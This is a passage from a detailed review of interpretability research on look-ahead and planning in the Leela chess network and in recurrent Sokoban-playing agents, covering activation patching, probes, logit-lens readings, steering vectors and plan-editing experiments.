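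L12H12, the head that Jenner and colleagues singled out, matters most in one type of puzzle, which dominates their set. It also plays a larger part when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, is more active when it doesn't. L12H17 moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's in some five-move puzzles, but has little effect in three-move ones.

In most types of five-move puzzle, patching the fifth move's target square lowers the log-odds of the correct *first* move. The effect is strongest when the opponent has just captured a piece and the player then moves elsewhere, as in type 11223. It is weakest when the fifth move captures the piece that the opponent has just moved, as in type 11233. Patching the third move's target square follows the same pattern, with a stronger effect in type 112 than in type 122.

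In some of these puzzles, L12H12 also carries information directly from the fifth move's target to the first, whereas the tree-climbing transformer's heads work back along the path one edge at a time. In type 11223, L12H12 links the fifth move to the third as well, so information may also travel back through a chain of moves.

The evidence for the seventh move is much weaker. Cruz collected about 2,200 seven-move puzzles and had to loosen the selection rules to get that many. Patching the seventh move's target square has a small effect in most puzzle types. In type 1123456, a probe for that square does only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of what the network can look ahead to. A safer summary is that Leela uses the fifth move in many puzzles and makes slight use, if any, of the seventh.

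### A general procedure or many stored patterns

These results bear on the main alternative explanation, that Leela has memorized patterns that span several moves. One such pattern might be, roughly, that a knight sacrifice works if the forced capture opens a line and a rook can reach that line on the next move. A network that recognized this pattern would have to check h4 and pass the result to g6, so it could produce all three effects that Jenner and colleagues found.

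Such a network could still count as looking ahead in the sense used here if it represents the rook's arrival on h4 as a future step and uses that representation to choose the knight move. It is unclear how general the process is. Unlike a store of patterns, which works only in the cases it covers, a general procedure could combine familiar moves into a line that never came up in training.

Cruz found that the same sequence of captures produces similar effects whether it happens on moves one to three or three to five, which suggests that Leela reuses some of its machinery at different distances. But the relevant heads change with the type of puzzle and with whether the line ends in mate, and a few five-move types don't fit the proposed rule. Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from "sophisticated pattern matching". Leela probably has some machinery that works across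 several distances and much that is specific to certain tactics.

### The opponent's missing replies

Neither study found that the opponent's moves had much direct effect, although a chess plan usually depends on them. Jenner and colleagues found that the target square of the second move was not unusually important in its own right. Cruz found no type of puzzle in which a separate square for the second or fourth move played a significant direct role. Probes can still find these squares with high accuracy, so the information is present in the network.

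This doesn't show that Leela ignores the opponent. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles are too obvious to matter, because they selected replies that were easy for the weak network to find. They also point out that hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look worse. In the example, if the network failed to account for the pawn capture, it might rate the knight move just as highly as before, so the log-odds would not fall.

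A better test would use positions in which a tempting first move fails to a single hard-to-see reply. If Leela avoids the tempting move because it represents that reply, removing the representation should make Leela play it. Neither study includes this experiment.

### Two lines at once

Cruz also looked for signs of search, using positions where the network is undecided between two first moves, A and B. The requirements were strict:

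- Leela gives each of the two first moves a probability of at least 30%.
- After either of them, it gives at least 70% to one reply and then at least 70% to one third move.
- The first and third moves of the two lines land on four different squares.
- One of the lines is the correct solution, and that solution does not end in checkmate.

Only 609 of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles met all the conditions. Cruz reports patching results for four types, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles. Patching the target square of first move B consistently makes first move A more likely, and vice versa. Patching the target square of the third move in B's line often also makes A more likely. The effects are smaller than in puzzles with one line, and they vary with the type of puzzle. In this test, L12H12 seems to carry information from the third move to the first within each line, with little exchange between the lines.

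The third-move result is good evidence that Leela represents continuations of both first moves in a single pass. This goes beyond the earlier experiments, and representing several candidate lines is one ingredient of search. The result is weaker evidence that the network compares those lines, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to 100%, so anything that lowers one move's probability raises the combined probability of the others.

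Suppose the network gives first moves A and B a probability of 45% each, and the remaining moves share 10%. If a patch lowers B's logit by 1 and changes no other logit, B falls to 23% and A rises to 63%. The network would not have reconsidered A or compared the two lines before scoring them. Two separate patterns, one supporting each first move, would produce the same result.

Search in the sense used here would require the network to evaluate where each line leads and to favor one line because of that evaluation. The final conversion to probabilities could be called a comparison because it ranks the moves, but every network that chooses among moves ranks them this way, including one that never looks ahead. The 609 puzzles are also poorly suited to finding a preference, because Cruz selected puzzles on which the network was undecided.

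The test therefore shows that Leela looks ahead along two lines in parallel, at least in some kinds of position, but it doesn't show that Leela searches. Researchers could test for search by changing how one line ends, for instance by making its last move lose a piece, and checking whether Leela switches to the other line. They would need to make this change inside the network, because changing the board would alter much else. The sample would probably remain small because few puzzles qualify.

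### No separate variable for winning

Neither study looked for or found an internal variable that represents winning and could be set to another goal. Their edits removed information about future moves but did not address what those moves were for.

The value head's win estimate is a prediction that the network doesn't use to choose a move, so it isn't such a variable. The value head and the part that scores moves run in parallel on the output of the same 15 layers. Swapping the value head's "win" and "loss" labels would therefore change the reported evaluation but not the move probabilities.

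The full engine is different because its search program uses the value estimates to choose which lines to explore. Swapping win and loss in those estimates would probably steer the search towards losing positions, although the network's move probabilities would still favour good moves. But the ability to take a new goal would come from the hand-written search, not from anything the network learned.

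There is also little reason to expect a separate goal variable inside the network. The tree-climbing transformer needed one because every prompt named a different goal. Leela's training always rewarded the same goal, winning for the side to move, so training could build that goal into the whole computation, including which future moves the network represents, which consequences it checks and how much each adds to a move's score. The network uses different heads for lines that end in mate and lines that don't, which is consistent with a goal spread across many mechanisms.

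That argument is about what training required, and a network can learn more structure than its task requires. To settle the matter, researchers would have to find a direction in the activations that makes Leela play competently for a loss or a draw across many positions. Making it play badly would not be enough, because a disrupted network makes random mistakes, whereas playing competently for a loss requires finding moves that force the opponent to win.

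## Chess positions where Leela finds the winning move and plays another

Jenner et al. and Cruz tested for look-ahead in puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that Leela fails some puzzles even though an intermediate layer favours the winning move. A much longer version from November 2026, retitled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, argues that look-ahead works in these positions but that a learned preference for safe play overrides the result.

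### Reading a move from every layer

The network normally converts its activations into move probabilities only after the last layer. A method called the *logit lens* makes that conversion earlier. To read layer 10, the researchers set the later layers' contributions to zero and pass the result to the part of the network that scores moves. This gives the move the network would choose without those layers.

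The researchers adapted the method slightly for Leela, which rescales the whole residual stream after every addition. They kept the later rescaling steps but dropped the constants those steps add. Keeping the constants would have changed the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

They then played the readings against each other at chess, with 400 games per pairing. Layers are numbered from 0, so the last of the 15 is layer 14.

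| Move read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input (no layers) | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

Playing strength rises at every layer, but unevenly. The six layers after layer 5 add only 124 points, while the last three add 1,151. Given the gap between them, the full network should score about 97% against layer 13.

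In early layers, Leela's ranking of moves correlates negatively with its final ranking, and the correlation stays low until about layer 12. In GPT-2 language models, by contrast, the correlation rises almost linearly from layer to layer.

The steady rise in strength suggests that the readings are meaningful. But Leela never uses them to choose its moves, and an intermediate layer may hold information in a form that the final stage converts into a move incorrectly. Saying that layer 10 "prefers" a move means only that this conversion produces that move.

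### A rook for a queen

A *forgotten puzzle* is one in which the correct first move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. In one example, White's rook on g3 stands between White's queen on f2 and Black's queen on h4. White wins as follows:

1. The rook captures on g7, giving check.
2. Black's king takes the rook.
3. White's queen, with the rook out of the way, takes the queen on h4.

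White gives up a rook and wins a queen. The logit lens gives these probabilities for the rook capture and two losing moves:

| Layer | Rook takes g7 (correct) | Queen takes a7 | King to f1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 27% | under 1% |
| 1 | 35% | 52% | under 1% |
| 6 | 65% | 30% | under 1% |
| 10 | 83% | 15% | under 1% |
| 12 | 81% | 8% | 6% |
| 13 | 51% | 2% | 30% |
| 14 (full network) | 32% | under 1% | 53% |

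The full network plays the king move. In a more extreme case, the winning move is a queen capture with check. Its probability reaches 88% at layer 12 and then falls to 6%. Leela moves its queen to c8 instead.

The table also shows why an early lead is weak evidence that the network has calculated anything. The rook capture already leads at layer 0, and its main rival through most of the layers is another capture, which loses badly. A simple bias toward captures could put both near the top. The queen puzzle looks similar, with the correct capture at 46% after layer 0 and three losing queen captures behind it. By layer 10 or 12, the correct move is far ahead of the other captures in both puzzles, which is harder to explain by a bias toward captures.

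### The forgotten set and the value head

Sandmann and colleagues started from the same Lichess puzzles and weak network as the earlier work. They kept puzzles in which the weak network gave the first move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply a probability above 70%. Leela also had to give more than 50% to each of the winning side's later moves, which suggests that it can work out the continuation once the first move has been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which they compared with 23,601 that Leela solves.

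In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Leela replaces it with a quiet move in 68.3%.

The value head, which estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss, seems at first to confirm that Leela can identify the better move. When the researchers applied it to positions after a move had been played, it rated the position after the correct move higher in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. In the example above, it gave White a 99.5% chance of winning after the rook capture and a 91.1% chance of losing after the king move.

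But for this test the researchers had to play the correct move first and run the network again. At the puzzle position, the value head gives the player an average winning chance of 21.6%, compared with 75.6% after the correct move. So the value head also fails to detect the win in the pass that produces the wrong move.

Sandmann and colleagues explain the low estimate as reflecting the value of the moves Leela is likely to play. Weighting the winning chance after each legal move by that move's probability gives an average of 23.0%, close to the direct estimate. The correct move accounts for more than half of that average, although its average probability is only 16.9%.

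This explanation doesn't fully account for the value head's failure to predict a win. The value head was trained on games that Leela played with search, and search finds the correct move in nearly all these positions. If the network had fully registered the winning line, its value head should arguably have predicted a win. The result is consistent with the network finding a promising line without assigning it a high chance of success.

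### Repeating the look-ahead tests

Leela can override a solution only if it has found one, so Sandmann and colleagues checked whether look-ahead still works in these positions. They repeated the three main tests of Jenner and colleagues, measuring the log-odds of the correct move even though Leela doesn't play it.

Patching the target square of the third move again had a much larger effect than patching unrelated squares. The researchers counted look-ahead as present if patching this square lowered the log-odds more than 95% of patches to random squares did. By this standard, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the test, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

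One attention weight in L12H12 links the third move's target square to the first's. Removing it lowered the correct move's log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, this had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the queen puzzle, it cut the correct move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Two of the other heads that Cruz identified, L12H17 and L13H3, showed a similar pattern. L11H10 and L11H13, which matter when a player recaptures on the same square, had no visible effect.

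Probes predicted the third move in the forgotten puzzles with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Part of this gap may be unrelated to look-ahead, because probes on a randomly initialized network also score lower on the forgotten puzzles. The third moves in those puzzles are probably harder to predict from the position alone.

These results are good evidence that the mechanism is active, but they don't establish whether it produced the correct move at the intermediate layer. To test this, the researchers took the 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13, then removed the L12H12 weight and read layer 13 again. The correct move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they removed all the head's other weights instead.

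Removing the matching weight in L13H3 as well raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% when each head's strongest other weight was removed instead. These figures are lower bounds because information can take other routes. However, more than half of the tested puzzles still lack direct evidence that the intermediate solution depended on look-ahead.

The test also provides no evidence about the 4,867 forgotten puzzles in which the correct move had lost first place before layer 13. In some of those, an early layer may have favoured a capture that happened to be right. There is therefore good evidence that Leela computes the solution and then discards it in a substantial minority of the set, and it plausibly does so in many of the rest.

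### Steering away from safe play

To find out what pushes the correct move down, the researchers measured what kind of move each layer favours. They used hand-written terms from the 2016 version of Stockfish, a chess engine that scored positions for qualities such as king safety and threats. If a move $m$ changes term $c$ by $\Delta c_m$ from the mover's point of view, and layer $\ell$ gives the move a probability of $\pi_\ell(m)$, then the layer's preference for that term is the expected change:

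$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

Suppose a layer assigns 60% probability to a move that improves king safety by 0.5 pawns and 40% to one that worsens it by 0.25. Its preference for king safety is then 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.2 pawns.

Across 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats or expose the opponent's king. The late layers shifted towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. This shift coincides with the loss of correct moves in forgotten puzzles, but may not be its cause.

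So the researchers steered the network against it. For a chosen term and layer, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the full network's preference for that term. They averaged this direction over 10,000 ordinary positions and all 64 squares to get a single vector of 768 numbers. They then scaled the vector to a fraction of the average length of the layer's activations and added it to, or subtracted it from, the activations at every square.

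The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats after layer 13. On 10,000 general puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. To avoid overstating the gain, the researchers chose the strength of the reduction on a random half of the puzzles and tested it on the other half, repeating this 200 times. Random vectors tuned the same way helped much less.

The same setting solved 71.7% of the separate forgotten set, which was not used to choose it. On the general puzzles, it solved 519 that Leela had failed and failed 129 that Leela had solved. It solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in this group and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These figures imply that roughly 450 of the 10,000 puzzles were forgotten and about 700 were never solved at any layer.

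The strongest evidence for the override account is that the steering vector is the same in every position. It carries no information about which move wins in a given position, so the information that identifies the correct move must already be in the network. But steering also fixed a third of the puzzles whose solutions no layer had ranked first, so it does more than restore solutions that late layers had displaced.

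One possibility is that it simply favours forcing moves. Almost all the forgotten solutions are forcing, so a push towards captures and checks would recover many of them without any concept of safety. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by measuring how closely each of 31 Stockfish terms tracks move types such as captures and checks. Terms that track them more closely did tend to steer somewhat better. But three of the four safety-related terms steered better than this relationship predicted, so move type seems to explain part of the effect and not all of it. (The fourth, own king safety, helped only in the last layers.)

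Adding a vector early in the network, after layer 2, that favoured exposing the opponent's king also raised the solve rate, to 92.1%, although Leela then failed 186 puzzles it had previously solved. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that this edit recovered, the probability of the correct move barely changed through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the gain appeared in the final layer. The early edit therefore seems to weaken the override rather than strengthen the solution.

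### What training would have asked for

Leela learned to predict the result of a search rather than to solve puzzles. If the search had favored the safe move in these positions, Leela would have been playing as it was trained to.

Sandmann and colleagues ran the search with its original training settings on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. Layer 13 came closer than the final output to the search's visit distribution, the training target, in 77.5% of puzzles, as measured by the training loss.

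This rules out the possibility that the training objective rewards the safe move in these positions, although the targets came from searches with the finished network, and an earlier network might have found the solution less often. Training may still have contributed to the failure, because the positions probably never came up in it. A tendency to rate sacrifices poorly lowers the average error over ordinary games, since most sacrifices lose, but it can raise the error in rare positions where a sacrifice wins.

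The last layer has clear benefits. Layer 13 ranks the correct move first in only 76.7% of the 23,601 solved puzzles. This comparison favours the final layer because it includes only puzzles that the final layer solved, but the tournament also shows a large gain.

In the complete engine, the search corrects most of these errors but needs more computation to do so. It solves 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when limited to 8 positions, 92.0% with 128 and 99.1% with 2,048. When the engine takes its move probabilities from layer 13 instead, it solves 75.3% with 8 positions, but the two versions are nearly equal at the largest limit.

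### A goal, a preference or a bias

The evidence that Leela overrides the correct move is strong, but the evidence for why it does so is weaker. Nobody has identified the heads or units that push the correct move down. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in every Leela network they examined, but ran their causal tests on only one. The Stockfish terms are also proxies for what the network represents, and they evaluate the board immediately after the move. When a player offers a queen, for instance, they can reflect that the queen is under attack but not that taking it allows mate.

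Given these limits, the late layers may favour cautious moves because of uncertainty about sacrifices, rather than a preference for safety in itself. Leela may have learned that sacrifices rarely work, and so require more evidence than its look-ahead can supply in one pass. The value head's low evaluations of the puzzle positions fit this reading. Steering against caution would help under either account, because puzzles are chosen for having a spectacular move that works.

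The edit adds a constant bias that shifts the activations by the same amount in every position. This changes which moves the network prefers, with less weight given to the opponent's threats. Nothing suggests that the edit changed a goal, since the steered network still plays to win and solves puzzles more often.

The steering vector also does not reveal a separate place where the goal of winning is stored. The experiments varied the vector's strength in both directions but measured only how many puzzles the network solved, which can't show whether Leela competently pursued safety at the expense of winning.

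## Plans inside a Sokoban-playing agent

The most closely studied planning agent plays the puzzle game Sokoban. It learned only from rewards in the game, unlike Leela, which had a search to imitate.

In the version of Sokoban used here, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid with a playable area of eight squares by eight. Stepping into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box pushed into a corner stays there permanently. Other mistakes only become apparent later. For example, pushing a box onto a target at the entrance to a corridor earns an immediate reward, but it may stop the player from reaching another box inside.

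Planning helps in Sokoban because some pushes are irreversible, and a player who always pushes the nearest box to the nearest target will often make the level impossible to solve. Programs can also generate huge numbers of new levels, so an agent can't rely on memorized solutions.

### An agent with no explicit model of the game

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent's architecture, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its core is a stack of recurrent layers, which keep a memory from one step to the next. The main version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a *tick*. This gives the agent nine layers of computation per move, and it carries its memory over to the next move.

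The memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each layer. The layers are convolutional, so each square's update uses information from that square and its immediate neighbours. Information about a square can therefore spread at most three squares per tick, although the network also passes a summary of the whole board to every square. After the third tick, a small output network reads the entire grid and chooses a move.

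No part of this design predicts what the board will look like after a move, lists plans, or compares them. Training rewarded the agent for putting a box on a target and for finishing the level, and penalized it slightly for every step.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to cope with new situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra time. DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen levels, compared with 96% for a feed-forward network with about 25 times as many parameters and 84% for an agent with an explicit, learned model of the game. Although DRC(3,3) had trained only on levels with four boxes, its success rate fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven.

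The most suggestive result is that the agent solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when it was made to stand still for up to ten steps at the start. These *thinking steps* give it more computation but no new information. A recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory showed no such gain.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and found a similar gain of 4.7% from six thinking steps. On the levels that the agent solved only with those steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. Extra time seems to help by preventing greedy pushes, as it would for a planner. It could also help an agent that doesn't plan but needs several ticks to finish applying its rules of thumb.

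### A plan laid out on the board

Bush and colleagues looked for a plan inside a DRC(3,3) agent of their own. They guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square, since each square's future depends mostly on its neighbours, and they defined two concepts:

- *Agent approach direction* records whether the agent will step onto this square again and, if so, from which direction it will next arrive.
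- *Box push direction* records whether the agent will push a box off this square and, if so, which way the next one will go.

Each concept has five classes: up, down, left, right and never. Suppose a box is three squares left of a target, and the agent is about to push it straight there. The box's square and the next two squares have the push direction "right", and the target has "never". Drawn as arrows, these labels trace the box's route.

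Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to read both concepts from the agent's memory at one square, or at a patch of three squares by three. The baseline probes read the raw board at the same squares. Most squares belong to the class "never", so a probe could score well on accuracy by giving that answer everywhere. The table instead averages the F1 scores for the five classes, with the agent's memory taken from layer 3:

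| Squares the probe reads | Agent's step, from memory | Agent's step, from raw board | Box push, from memory | Box push, from raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 3×3 patch | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat, because it uses only what the raw board shows at that square, such as empty floor. The probe on the agent's memory also reads only one square, and with 160 parameters it can't compute a route, so the network must have carried information about the route from other squares to that one. A randomly initialized network, the baseline in the chess work, would have been a stricter comparison because it also mixes information between squares. Probes did worse on early training checkpoints, although a less skilled agent may also be harder to predict.

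The agent plans many steps ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe for box directions on difficult levels, and it correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, which is longer than the median training-set solution of 30 steps.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves. If it did, a probe should be able to read the move three steps ahead from the agent's memory. Probes for the next ten moves did only somewhat better than probes on the raw board, even though they read the whole grid. The plan is more like a map with directions marked on its squares than a list of moves.

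This is strong evidence that the agent forms plans, the first condition for planning. The arrows join into connected routes from boxes to targets, and each route fixes the order of one box's pushes. The map does not directly show the order in which the agent will deal with the boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted the next box fairly well with a separate probe, but editing that information changed the agent's behaviour in only 5.5% of cases.

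### Sending the agent the long way round

To find out whether the arrows influence the agent's moves, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In one kind, all the boxes and targets lie in the same region, and the agent can walk there by either of two paths. Left alone, it takes the short path. The researchers then edit its memory in two places:

1. At every square of the short path, they add the probe's vector for "never", which represents the agent as not stepping there again. They repeat this at every step.
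2. At the first square of the long path, they add the vector for the direction in which the agent would step onto it, such as "down". They stop once the agent has done so.

The agent now walks the long path and solves the level from there. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, a probe applied after four moves shows arrows along the long path. The researchers edited only the path's first square, so the agent seems to fill in the rest of the route itself.

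A second kind of level tests the routes of boxes. Three boxes stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route. The edits are the same, except that they use the vectors for box pushes and the directional edit goes on the box's starting square. There are 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. An edit counts as a success only if the agent solves the level by the long route.

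| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the agent's path varied widely across the random vectors, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points at layer 3, so some of the vectors must have diverted the agent quite often. Any disturbance along the short path may sometimes make the agent avoid it. The box result at layer 3 is clearer, because random vectors almost never produced the longer route.

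When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" edits, success rates fell much further for the agent's path than for the box's route. The researchers suggest that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding squares marked "never", while it plans box routes more by extending arrows.

These levels are simple and made for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues ran their edits on difficult levels from the standard benchmark, where adding a fixed vector was not precise enough. They made the smallest change that raises the probe's score for the chosen direction to a set value $\alpha$:

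$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

Here $h$ is the memory at one square and $p$ is the probe's vector. With $\alpha = 30$, a direction that scores 12 gets a push of 18, and one that already scores 35 gets none. The intervention also sets the scores of the other directions to zero.

Edits to box directions changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures seemed to involve pushes that would have trapped the box, so the researchers also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked, which was in 82.5% of cases. But if three independent attempts each had a 49.3% chance of working, at least one would work in 87% of cases, so the 82.5% figure doesn't show that traps explain the failures.

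Edits to the agent's own direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, far below the success rates in the shortcut levels. The tests differ, since Bush and colleagues marked a whole path, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square where the box or agent currently stood. The order in which the agent plans may also matter. Bush and colleagues noticed that the agent's box routes contain fewer mistakes than its own path, and they suspect that it plans the box routes first and adds its own steps afterwards. If so, an edit to those steps would conflict with the unchanged box plan.

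Together the two studies give good evidence that the agent's plans influence what it does. The agent can also revise its plans. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a poor plan on it, it usually formed a better one and followed that.

### Plans that change before the agent moves

The remaining condition is that the agent evaluates its plans. Bush and colleagues first showed that plans improve with computation. They made the agent wait for five steps in 1,000 levels, and they read its plan after each of the 15 ticks. The plans became steadily better at predicting how the agent and the boxes would later move.

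As individual plans form, the agent appears to extend several routes at once, working forward from boxes and backward from targets until the routes meet. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) looks for the weights behind this process in the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained. The agent also revises some routes before acting on them. In one level, its first plan sends two boxes to the same target, although one of the boxes can't reach any other target. Within a few ticks, the other box has a route to a different target.

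The clearest case is the corridor problem, in which a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. At first the agent plans to push the near box onto the near target, which would seal the corridor. During thinking steps, the agent extends a path backward from the far box towards the entrance. Once the path reaches the near target, the agent changes its plan and pushes the near box out of the way instead.

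If the agent needs time to extend that path, longer corridors should require more thinking steps. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps with corridors of length 2, two with length 10, and three with length 14. Discovering the conflict by extending a route would produce this pattern, while a rule of thumb about corridor entrances wouldn't obviously do so.

Bush and colleagues also tested the conflict with an edit on 200 levels of this type, none of which the agent could solve without thinking steps. They added a single arrow to the target at the entrance, representing the agent as stepping there on its way into the corridor. The agent then solved levels it would otherwise have failed, and the edit worked very well at layer 2. To solve these levels, the agent had to push the near box aside, although the researchers had not edited that box's square.

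This experiment deserves more attention than the shortcut results because changing a later step altered an earlier one. Adding an arrow directing the box to move aside worked no better than a random vector at layer 2, but at layer 3 it worked better than the edit to the agent's step. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between plans at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3.

Even so, the evidence for evaluation is weaker than for the other two conditions. Detecting that a box would block a path is a narrow prediction about consequences. Most of the remaining evidence is five examples of each kind of repair, in levels designed to make the repair easy to see. Nobody has counted how often the agent fixes a bad plan across ordinary levels.

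When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the agent found another way round. But when they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent did not switch to it in two of the five examples. An agent that compared each plan with its alternatives should have switched. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the agent treats some routes as complete and stops working on them.

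Bush and colleagues say the agent's algorithm resembles a bidirectional search, because it extends routes from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. They found no representation of a plan's value, and the benefit of thinking time didn't track how much work A*, a standard search program, needed for the same level. The two descriptions are compatible if the agent builds one plan from several places at once and repairs it where it fails. That would be planning, but not search in the sense used here.

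### Pacing to gain time

The agent that Taufeeque and colleagues trained had no action for standing still. It sometimes walked in a small circle, returning to where it started without touching a box. Each step incurred a penalty, so training should have removed this behavior unless it helped. The researchers propose that the agent circles to gain time to finish its plan.

The timing of the cycles fits this explanation, since most of the 13,702 recorded on medium-difficulty levels began within the first five steps, when a mistake can still ruin the level. On hard levels, plans were also worse when a cycle began, with an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at matching moments outside cycles. They then improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 elsewhere.

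Thinking steps can also replace cycles. Adding six at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. In another test, the researchers made the agent stand still when it was about to walk in a circle, for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same route as it had after circling for 30 steps or more. The circling evidently contributed little beyond extra time.

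To test whether training encourages the delay, Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the agent with an option to wait. The penalty was 0.1 for a move and between 0.05 and 0.1 for waiting. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more the agent waited, while the total number of steps it spent waiting or circling stayed about the same.

If the delay were useless, training should have eliminated it, since a skipped step carries no penalty. The agent apparently kept the delay and accepted the lower penalty for it. The result isn't perfectly clean, because the share of levels solved also ranged from 70% to 60% across these agents, and Taufeeque and colleagues accept that some cycles are accidental. But several independent tests indicate that most of the pacing gives the agent more time to compute, and none of them relies on the probes alone.

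### Levels larger than any in training

The DRC's recurrent layers can run on a board of any size because they apply the same weights at every square. Only the output network needs a fixed board size. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes that read the next move from each square in layer 3, then combined the results into a single choice. On medium-difficulty levels, this choice matched the original output network's 77.9% of the time.

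The modified agent solved 64 of 484 levels that exceeded the training size in both dimensions, and 221 of 486 that did not. The largest had three to four times the area and number of boxes of any training level. The agent solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 but failed at every larger size, however many thinking steps it had.

These successes show that much of the planning happens in the recurrent layers and doesn't depend on the size of the training boards. The low success rate is harder to interpret, since the agent now also chooses its moves less reliably. The zigzag result suggests a limit on how long a route the agent can plan, because giving it more time didn't help.

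### Training checkpoints and other agents

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent after every million training steps for the first 50 million. Copies whose plans the probes could read more accurately also gained more from thinking steps. One would expect this if the agent uses the extra time to work on its plan, but it is only a correlation, and many abilities improve together early in training. In a more specific comparison, the copies that solved more levels with thinking steps also improved their plans more during those steps.

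The same methods gave similar results in other Sokoban agents. A DRC with nine layers and one tick per move solved 94.2% of unseen levels, and one with a single layer and nine ticks solved 84.9%. Both represented the two concepts and changed their routes after edits, so this kind of planning doesn't require repeated ticks. However, the single-layer agent gained only 0.8% from thinking steps.

Recurrence may not be necessary for planning either. Bush and colleagues trained a feed-forward network of 24 blocks, which has no memory between moves. Probes read its plans for the boxes with increasing accuracy up to about block 10, and its plans for its own steps up to about block 16, so it may plan the boxes' moves first. Yet edits to its plans worked especially well at the first block, even though the probes were less accurate there.

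All these agents play Sokoban, so Bush and colleagues also probed a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan. The agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it, and after taking a power pill it can attack them for 20 turns. The results are preliminary and come from probing. Like Sokoban, Mini PacMan takes place on a grid where most events are local, which suits a memory laid out like the board. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that it is still open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an environment without that structure.

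### A different route to the same targets

The shortcut edits show that the agent's plan can be edited, but they didn't retarget the agent to a new goal. They changed how it reached its existing goal, and an edit counted as a success only if every box still ended up on a target.

The agent takes the positions of the targets from the board, since they differ in every level. It forms plans even when the researchers remove its character from the board, and the arrows still run from boxes to targets, though in some of these levels the plan later fades. The aim of moving boxes onto targets stays the same across levels.

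Taufeeque and colleagues came closest to editing the agent's goal when they tried to change which target it would fill next. This worked in 4.6% of cases, and the intervention only selected among targets already on the board. The main experiments in both studies did not test whether the agent could be made to deliver a box to an ordinary square or keep boxes away from targets. It is therefore unknown whether the agent has an internal variable for "target" that could be moved to a new square to redirect its planning.

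## How the Sokoban agent's weights build a plan

The probe studies showed that the Sokoban agent stores arrows on an internal map of the board and follows them, but not how it works out where the arrows go. To find out, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of the DRC(3,3) agent that Taufeeque and colleagues had trained for the earlier study. Their paper, *Interpreting learned search*, appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

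The agent uses the same weights in every level, though its activations differ, so a correct explanation based on the weights should also hold in levels that nobody has examined.

### Channels that hold the arrows

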